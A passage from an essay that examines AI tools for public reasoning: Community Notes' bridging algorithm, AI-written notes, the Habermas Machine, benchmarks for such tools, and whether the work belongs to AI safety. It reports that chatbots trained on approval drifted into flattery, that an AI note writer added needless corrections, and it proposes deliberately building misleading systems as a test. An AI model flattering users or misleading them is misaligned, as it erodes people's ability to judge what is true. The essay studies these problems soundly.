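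One of Finnveden's goals is "asymmetric persuasion", in which AI is much better at convincing people of true things than of anything else. The conspiracy experiments described earlier suggest that some asymmetry is easy to achieve, since a simple instruction to be accurate weakened the case for a conspiracy theory much more than the case against it. Achieving it still depends on the company running the model wanting to do so.

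Finnveden worries that much technical work in this area won't last, because larger models will make it obsolete or companies will do it better for profit. Finnveden therefore favours projects such as experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check.

### Five proposed tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools and the difficulties each would face:

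| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Any web page, plus readers' reactions | A short correction that most readers would find helpful | Few people adopt it, or they trust a distorted version |
| Rhetoric highlighting | An article and the works it cites | Marks on misleading sentences, with reasons | Checking every sentence costs too much |
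| Reliability tracking | A public figure's past claims, predictions and promises | A track record for each type of claim | Vague claims, disputed facts, lawsuits, people deleting old statements |
| Epistemic virtue evals | An AI system's answers to test questions | Public scores for calibration, bias, flattery and so on | Developers train for the scores, or nobody reads them |
| Provenance tracing | A claim and its chain of sources | The original evidence and a rating of each link | Errors build up along the chain, and it may be useful only at large scale |

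Forethought estimates that a note on a post would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. But highlighting rhetoric in everything one person reads could cost from one dollar to hundreds of dollars an hour.

Provenance tracing would help in the town where residents copied one another's choices. A newcomer who heard that 40 neighbours drank the tap water could find out that all 40 choices were based on two people's clues. But the tool would have to be very accurate. If it gets each link right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets a whole ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time.

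People have reason to seek control of any tool that tells others what to trust. Whoever chooses the reference sources for a reliability tracker has a lot of influence over which politicians it flags as unreliable. Forethought suggests letting users choose their own trusted sources on controversial subjects, but a user who trusts only one party's newspapers would then get ratings that match their existing views. Developers could also build a misleading tool by accident if they trained it on what readers find convincing. Once people rely on such a tool, they may use it to judge competing tools. Publishing the method and the individual assessments would help outsiders notice a bias, although most users would never look at them.

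### How Community Notes chooses a note

The first of these tools already exists in a limited form. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An early version, called Birdwatch, required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", so a large group with one point of view could push its notes through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating like this:

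Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n. Their product raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. The software estimates all of these from the ratings, so raters don't have to report their politics.

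According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

Suppose a post says the town's water is safe, and 100 people each rate two notes on it. Ninety of them oppose the council (f_u = 1) and ten support it (f_u = −1). All are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.3. Note A accuses the council of hiding the lead to protect its donors, and only the council's opponents find it helpful. Note B links to the laboratory's report, and everyone finds it helpful. Ignoring some statistical adjustments, the values that fit these ratings are:

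| | Opponents' ratings | Supporters' ratings | i_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A (f_n = 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.2 | No |
| Note B (f_n = 0) | 0.3 + 0.7 + 0 = 1 | 0.3 + 0.7 − 0 = 1 | 0.7 | Yes |

The old rule would have published both notes, since 90% of raters found Note A helpful. Under the new rule, more votes from the council's opponents wouldn't help Note A, because the note's viewpoint already explains those votes.

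The main adjustment pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings, which protects against flukes but slows publication. By Laprevotte's approximation, Note B would need about 12 ratings, split evenly between the two sides, to reach 0.40.

Opponents can agree on something false. If both sides believed that boiling water removes lead, everyone might give a poor rating to a note correcting them. X also represents a viewpoint as a single number, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, so the model could miss a dispute that divides people differently, such as one between landlords and tenants. Raters can also manipulate the system. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, and research showing that accounts can gain influence by faking agreement across party lines.

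### Effects on sharing

Notes seem to slow the spread of the posts they appear on. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimates that reposts fall by 62% once a note is visible. The notes also tend to be accurate, at least in medicine. One study found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely correct.

But Laprevotte reports that X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and cites research in which about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by then. A note that prevents 62% of the last fifth of a post's reposts prevents only about 12% of the total. Showing notes two hours after posting would have cut total reposts by an estimated 53%.

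This may explain why studies disagree. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an analysis that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Individual notes could work well even if the programme reaches too few posts, too late, to change much overall. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites findings that, as side effects, notes lead to angrier replies and can bring more followers to the accounts they correct.

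A better publication rule would help somewhat. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published an additional 35,945. But the notes that both systems chose would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier, so much of the delay would remain.

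### Notes written by AI

AI can help more with the delay because it can write notes quickly. X has allowed AI systems to propose notes since September 2025, but human volunteers still rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of published notes by 86%. In June 2026, a single AI writer run by X's team wrote 52% of published notes. Among posts with a published note, 42% had proposals only from AI and 30% only from humans, so the two groups partly cover different posts.

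Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, so an outside comparison is useful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. However, the AI usually had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes came later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Raters on the left, right and centre all gave the AI notes more "helpful" ratings on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right.

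The AI's most common distinctive fault was correcting posts that didn't need it. Raters called the AI's note unnecessary in 37% of ratings that were at least partly critical, compared with 26% for human notes on the same posts. The AI often mistook jokes or opinions for factual claims.

X's own AI note writer raises a different concern because X trained it on notes that people had found helpful, and it deletes its proposals when early ratings suggest they will fail. Training chatbots on approval encouraged flattery. Notes need approval from people who usually disagree, which is a much better target but still not the same as accuracy. If one writer produces half of all published notes, any mistake that both sides find plausible could appear on thousands of posts. Volunteers would have to catch it, and people in the persuasion experiments were poor at spotting an AI's false claims. X has published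 the writer's code, so outsiders can at least look for such problems.

### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes looks for statements that opponents both accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that writes them. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A group of about five people uses it as follows:

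1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election to choose the best.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the group votes again.

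The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In 75 groups, one member was trained to act as the mediator and offered a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This modest lead over amateurs is weak evidence of how the AI would compare with professional mediators. The AI wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length.

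The AI reduced disagreement within groups. In one set of groups, the share in which everybody took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together, so seeing other views was not enough. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, but their opinions had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, so the statements didn't simply follow the majority.

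Several critics reject the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and other writers' concern that the designers' choices about what to optimise are political. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the participants never talk to each other. It is also uncertain whether the approach can scale. A model could read a thousand opinions, but people still have to find time to write and reply, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. Not every kind of AI improves a discussion, either. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), where groups divided money between charities, people felt no more satisfied or heard with an AI facilitator than without one.

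The Habermas Machine does not check facts, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, and this is its most serious limit for collective epistemics. If five residents shared the same wrong idea about lead, the system would give them a clear, popular statement that repeated the error. Its first step would still help the town in the water example, because residents would write down their clues before seeing what anyone else had chosen. But the system was trained to maximise endorsement, so whether those clues stayed in the group's statement would depend on whether people liked reading them.

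### A target, a benchmark and a baseline

Tools for public reasoning need a target as easy to score as forecasting's if they are to become a research area too. Popularity is easy to measure, but a tool could become more popular without teaching anyone anything.

A better target would be how well people judge new claims after using the tool. Researchers could randomly assign 3,000 people to use the tool, an ordinary assistant built on the same model, or a search engine. A month after taking these away, they would ask everyone for probabilities on new questions about the same subjects. The ordinary assistant is the most important baseline because comparing the tool with it shows what the tool adds beyond what a better general model would have achieved anyway.

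Calibration alone would be a poor way to score this test. If half of the claims are true, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. The log score used in forecasting tournaments rewards both calibration and knowledge. The resident who heard about three favourable studies, and was 89% sure that the unsafe water was safe, would score −2.2, compared with −0.12 if she had heard about all nine studies.

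Researchers could make such a benchmark hard to game by writing the questions after the developers have finished the tool, and by including some on which both political sides share a misconception. Forethought suggests swapping the party or company named in a question to see whether a model's judgement changes, and varying the tests so that developers can't train for them. Finnveden proposes having one team make a forecasting system as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether users notice. Researchers should also check whether the tool's users start making the same mistakes.

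Some studies measure parts of this. Wojcik and colleagues found in survey experiments that notes made people less likely to agree with misleading claims, and the first conspiracy study found that corrected beliefs lasted two months. Both studies tested claims that people had seen corrected, so they don't show whether people got better at judging new ones.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the effects of AI conversations with those of deliberative polls, in which ordinary people study and discuss an issue before giving their views. This approach may suit questions of value that have no correct answer. Conversations with six AI models changed opinions in broadly similar directions to the polls but, unlike the polls, did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. A model could match the polls without making anyone better informed, and a developer could train it on the published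 results.

### Who would use the tools and pay for them

A tool that passed all these tests might still go unused. Forethought expects that most people won't look for such tools, so it suggests building them into websites and browsers people already use, or giving them to experts whom others rely on. Building them into existing products depends on the companies that run those products. Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025 but publishes only 6% of proposed notes. According to Laprevotte, Meta has concluded that it can't extend the pilot to more countries because its system is too slow and too easy to manipulate.

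Volunteers' time is limited too. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes on X still waiting for a decision had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for publication. AI can write more notes, but people have to rate each one.

Commercial incentives often work against these tools. A platform that sells advertising earns money from popular posts, including those that would spread less with a fact-checking note attached. A company whose AI assistant tells users they are wrong has to compete with assistants that agree with them. Checking a widely read claim is cheap, but each reader gains so little from it that few would pay.

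Forethought suggests starting with customers who have a stronger reason to pay, such as financial firms that want to know which companies' statements are reliable. Their payments could fund early development, but a firm that trades on such information has good reason to keep it private.

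## Whether this work belongs to technical AI safety

Someone can think that AI's effects on public reasoning matter a great deal and still want AI safety researchers to leave them to others. The case for leaving them out has five premises:

1. Other fields already do the work.
2. The problem is social, not technical.
3. The harm is not catastrophic.
4. Safety researchers have no special advantage in studying it.
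5. Judging what the public believes is politically hazardous.

The third would be enough for someone who defines AI safety as preventing catastrophe. The others matter more to someone who accepts that the harm is serious and wants to know who should deal with it.

### Other fields already do the work

Psychologists ran the first conspiracy experiments, doctors measured the fall in adenoma detection, and economists modelled the collapse of general knowledge, so this premise has something going for it. Three existing fields come closest to covering the subject:

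| Field | What it studies | Common methods | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation research | How false or misleading claims spread, who believes them, and what corrects them | Surveys, experiments, analysis of social media posts | Records of private conversations with chatbots |
| AI ethics | Bias, privacy, accountability and AI's other effects on people and institutions | Audits of AI systems, case studies, consulting the people affected | Recommendations specific enough to build into a model |
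| Human-computer interaction | How people use, understand and trust computer systems | Interviews, usability tests, laboratory experiments | Large samples followed for a long time |

Researchers in all three usually also cannot see or change how a company trains its models. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and the data used to shape a model's behaviour. A psychologist could show that a flattering assistant makes people less willing to apologise, but could not change the reward signal that produced the flattery.

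AI safety and AI ethics researchers also work somewhat separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences and found 6,442 about safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

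Some of their other results make the gap look smaller. Of those same authors, 51% had matched keywords from both fields. A randomly chosen safety researcher and ethics researcher had a 16.9% chance of being linked by a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of that concentration doesn't depend on the division between safety and ethics.

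The labels are a particular problem for this subject because "misinformation" is an ethics keyword, while "truthfulness" and "honesty" are safety keywords. Two papers on the same chatbot's false answers could therefore be assigned to different fields. The study also leaves out journals, where many psychologists and political scientists publish, so it provides little evidence of how far safety researchers are from most misinformation research.

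### Cuts to misinformation research since 2024

The first premise depends on the other fields being able to continue their work, which has become doubtful for misinformation research in the United States.

The Stanford Internet Observatory was one of the best-known US university groups studying false information about elections. In 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the observatory's founding director and research director had left and that it would not study future elections. A House subcommittee was investigating its staff, and two of them faced a private lawsuit, according to Michigan Public (2024). The observatory denied that outside pressure had closed it. It said that its founding grants would soon run out and that it would keep working on child safety and other online harms.

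In 2026 a federal judge dismissed a three-year-old suit against disinformation researchers and their institutions because the plaintiffs could not trace the suppression of their posts to the researchers. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which strongly favors the researchers, reports that many of them had by then cut back their work or changed jobs.

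The federal government cut funding next. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American research, announced that it would no longer support work to combat misinformation that "could be used to infringe on" free speech. Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* confirmed that 25 grants worth $24.5 million had ended, with about $7.5 million unspent. Indicator estimated the total loss at around $30 million, but this figure is rough because only 28 of the researchers it contacted had replied, and those who had lost grants may have been more likely to reply. A month later an official working at the NSF wrote that the White House had "just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated", as FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026)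 reported.

The courts have since reversed some of the government's actions. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal over cancelled grants at the University of California. That leaves in place a ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) puts the grants at roughly a billion dollars. But the case concerned grants that agencies had linked to diversity programmes, so the ruling does not automatically restore money for misinformation research. Another court has suspended a policy of denying visas to, or deporting, foreign researchers and fact-checkers whose work the government regards as censorship. That case continues, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute,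 which helped to bring it (*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*).

Other losses may be harder to reverse. Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* reports that the NSF plans to phase out an office that funds 64% of American social science research, and that researchers have sued to stop it. *The Past, Present and Future of the US Information Integrity Field* (Jackson, 2025) described a funding gap too large to realistically fill. Fact-checking has held up better. The *Duke Reporters' Lab 2026 census* (Social Science Research Council, 2026) counted 437 remaining projects in June 2026, although more than 30 had stopped posting in 2025 and only 10 had begun.

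The first premise was therefore more convincing in 2023 than it is now, at least in the United States. But the cuts do not show that safety researchers should take over. Many of the people who lost grants already know how to run the surveys and experiments. A foundation worried about AI and public beliefs could pay them to continue, which would probably be cheaper than training somebody else.

### The problem is social, not technical

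Shah and colleagues relied on this premise when they left out structural risks that call for new norms or institutions. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint about AI ethics, that a demand for "justice" gives an engineer little guidance on what to change in a model.

In "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson reject the division and argue for a sociotechnical approach, which treats an AI system and the people and institutions around it as one system. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, they argue that the prevailing technical agenda cannot settle how to hold companies accountable or how to govern a technology that may transform society. This is a good reason for safety researchers to consider more than the model, but it doesn't show that they are the right people to design a regulator.

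*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into 15 proposals. Three directly concern public reasoning: tracking the effects of AI in social media and language models, building tools to reduce polarisation, and making sure that AI systems' influence on people is beneficial "or at least non-manipulative". Researchers could make progress on all three without founding a new institution.

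Curtis and colleagues also left out ideas that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions. Their agenda therefore doesn't include the remedies that Shah and colleagues had in mind. In their proposal on combining many people's preferences, Curtis and colleagues also acknowledge that no formal method can decide who should have a say.

Most of these harms have a technical part and a social part. In the town with the suspect water, residents' distrust of the council is a social problem that no change to a chatbot will repair. Whether the chatbot mentions all nine studies or only the three reassuring ones is a technical problem, because it depends on how a company built the chatbot. The premise is a good reason to leave the distrust to others, but not the chatbot's choice of studies.

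### The harm is not catastrophic

Safety researchers are few, and some of them think advanced AI could kill everyone. If they are right, time spent studying flattery by AI models leaves less time for preventing a far worse harm. Hendrycks and colleagues included public reasoning in their 2021 agenda, but they defined the field with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", roughly those that are distant, or unlikely but extreme.

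In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. They oppose limiting the field to catastrophes, partly because minor and catastrophic harms often share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in the text it learned from. They also argue that much central safety work, such as explaining what happens inside a model, applies to harms of any size.

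A different reply accepts the focus on catastrophe. A society that reasons badly will be slower to notice a dangerous AI system, agree on what to do and correct a failed policy, so damage to public reasoning makes every other risk from AI harder to manage. Suppose a society faces five independent dangers and has a 95% chance of handling each. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

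If worse reasoning lowers the chance of avoiding each danger to 93%, the total risk rises to about 30%. Eliminating one of the five dangers would have lowered the original total by about 4 points. A small decline in reasoning could therefore raise the total risk by more than solving one problem completely would reduce it.

This argument could justify including almost anything, since better schools and honest courts would also improve a society's handling of AI. The two-point drop in the example is also invented. Nobody has measured how much chatbots affect a government's ability to manage a crisis, and sceptics doubt that misinformation has large effects.

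Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition excludes some of these cases. Ordinary school funding would not count because it doesn't aim to reduce harm from AI. Neither would a forecasting system meant only to prevent a nuclear war, although the 2021 agenda proposed forecasting partly for that purpose. But a school class on resisting persuasive chatbots would qualify. A stricter test would help for a technical agenda. It would require that an AI system contribute to the harm and that the project measure or change something about that system or its use. Work on sycophancy or on errors shared between models would pass this test, but the class would fail it even if it did more good.

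Passing this test would not settle how much money a project deserves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders to compare all safety projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, without automatically favoring those aimed at catastrophes. This is fair in principle, but a funder who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will rank the same projects very differently from one who puts it at 0.01%.

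### Safety researchers have no special advantage

Knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone find a representative sample of voters or persuade 400 towns to take part in a survey. Lukas Finnveden also worries that AI companies will do much of the technical work better.

The premise holds for surveys but not for research on models. Safety researchers already build tests for hidden behaviour, study how training rewards go wrong, and check whether fixing one fault causes another. Work on sycophancy needs all of these skills, as does comparing the errors of 71 models, which requires no survey.

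However, only company employees have part of this advantage, not safety researchers in general. An independent safety researcher has no more access to conversation logs than an outside psychologist does, while a psychologist who works for the company might have plenty. Employees are also less free to publish. Strauss and colleagues observe that the people best placed to see the risks of AI products have financial and reputational reasons to downplay them.

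### Judging public belief is politically hazardous

Anyone who labels a belief as misinformation claims to know the truth, and may be wrong. An article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site quotes Kasisomayajula Viswanath, a Harvard researcher who chaired a committee that had to define the term, as saying that "the consensus can turn out to be wrong, too".

The hazard is also practical. If an AI safety institute began to rule on political claims, its opponents might try to cut its budget, and its work on cyberattacks or loss of control could suffer too. This fear is reasonable given what has happened to misinformation researchers since 2024.

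Researchers can do much of this work without ruling on disputed beliefs. An evaluator could ask an assistant about the water once as a supporter of the council and once as an opponent, then check whether it describes the same nine studies both times. This tests for flattery, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the town should buy new pipes. Choosing the studies still takes judgement, but far less than deciding what residents should think.

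Neutral methods may not protect a researcher's funding, though. One of the cancelled NSF grants was for educational material about AI and merely had the word "misinformation" in its abstract. At least two others were for technology to confirm that images and videos are authentic. *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that agencies have admitted screening University of California grants for keywords that included vaccine hesitancy. Some researchers have responded by choosing blander words, according to *In a hyperpolarized climate, some US researchers are abandoning the label "disinformation"* (Gulfshore Business). This might get a project past a keyword search, but would also make the work harder for other researchers to find.

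Leaving the subject unstudied has a political downside too. A company that sells a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot answers questions about vaccines and elections, whether or not anyone studies the results. Without outside research, the company would make those decisions with less scrutiny.

### Three ways to divide the work

AI safety could make public reasoning a separate research area, with its own posts, grants and conferences, and with people whose careers depended on it. This would be the most expensive option, because the area would have to hire or train specialists in surveys and field experiments while competing with other safety work for money. It would also be an obvious political target. Another risk is repeating the experience of the 2021 agenda, where forecasting made more measurable progress than protecting the public did. Some people who already study social harms might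 also resist. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) was wary when the US Vice President put harms to communities and institutions under the heading of AI safety.

Joint projects would bring members of the fields together for particular studies but leave the fields as they are. One precedent is a November 2023 workshop where safety researchers talked with ethics researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Another is the 2024 sociotechnical agenda, which grew out of similar meetings. Roytburg and Miller want conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and say that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

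The main drawbacks of joint work are the time it takes and the risk to a young researcher's career if neither field fully values the result. A large study also needs money and a company's cooperation. In the staggered release to 400 towns described earlier, surveying the 80,000 people twice at $5 a survey would cost $800,000, on top of the company's cost of delaying an update. But no single field could do that study well, so joint work seems worth the trouble for questions about whole populations.

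The third option is a clear handover, in which each field finishes its part and passes on something the next can use. For flattery, psychologists would find out how much agreement it takes to mislead people. Safety researchers would turn the finding into a test and a change to training, the company would apply both, and survey researchers would check whether the public was better off. This option needs the least new money because each group keeps to what it knows, and it suits faults that a test of one model can detect. But the groups have to agree on definitions and data formats, and an error that ten companies' models share could easily fall outside every group's responsibility.

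Handing this work over also requires a recipient with the money to do it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in April 2025, the same month the NSF began cancelling grants for misinformation research.
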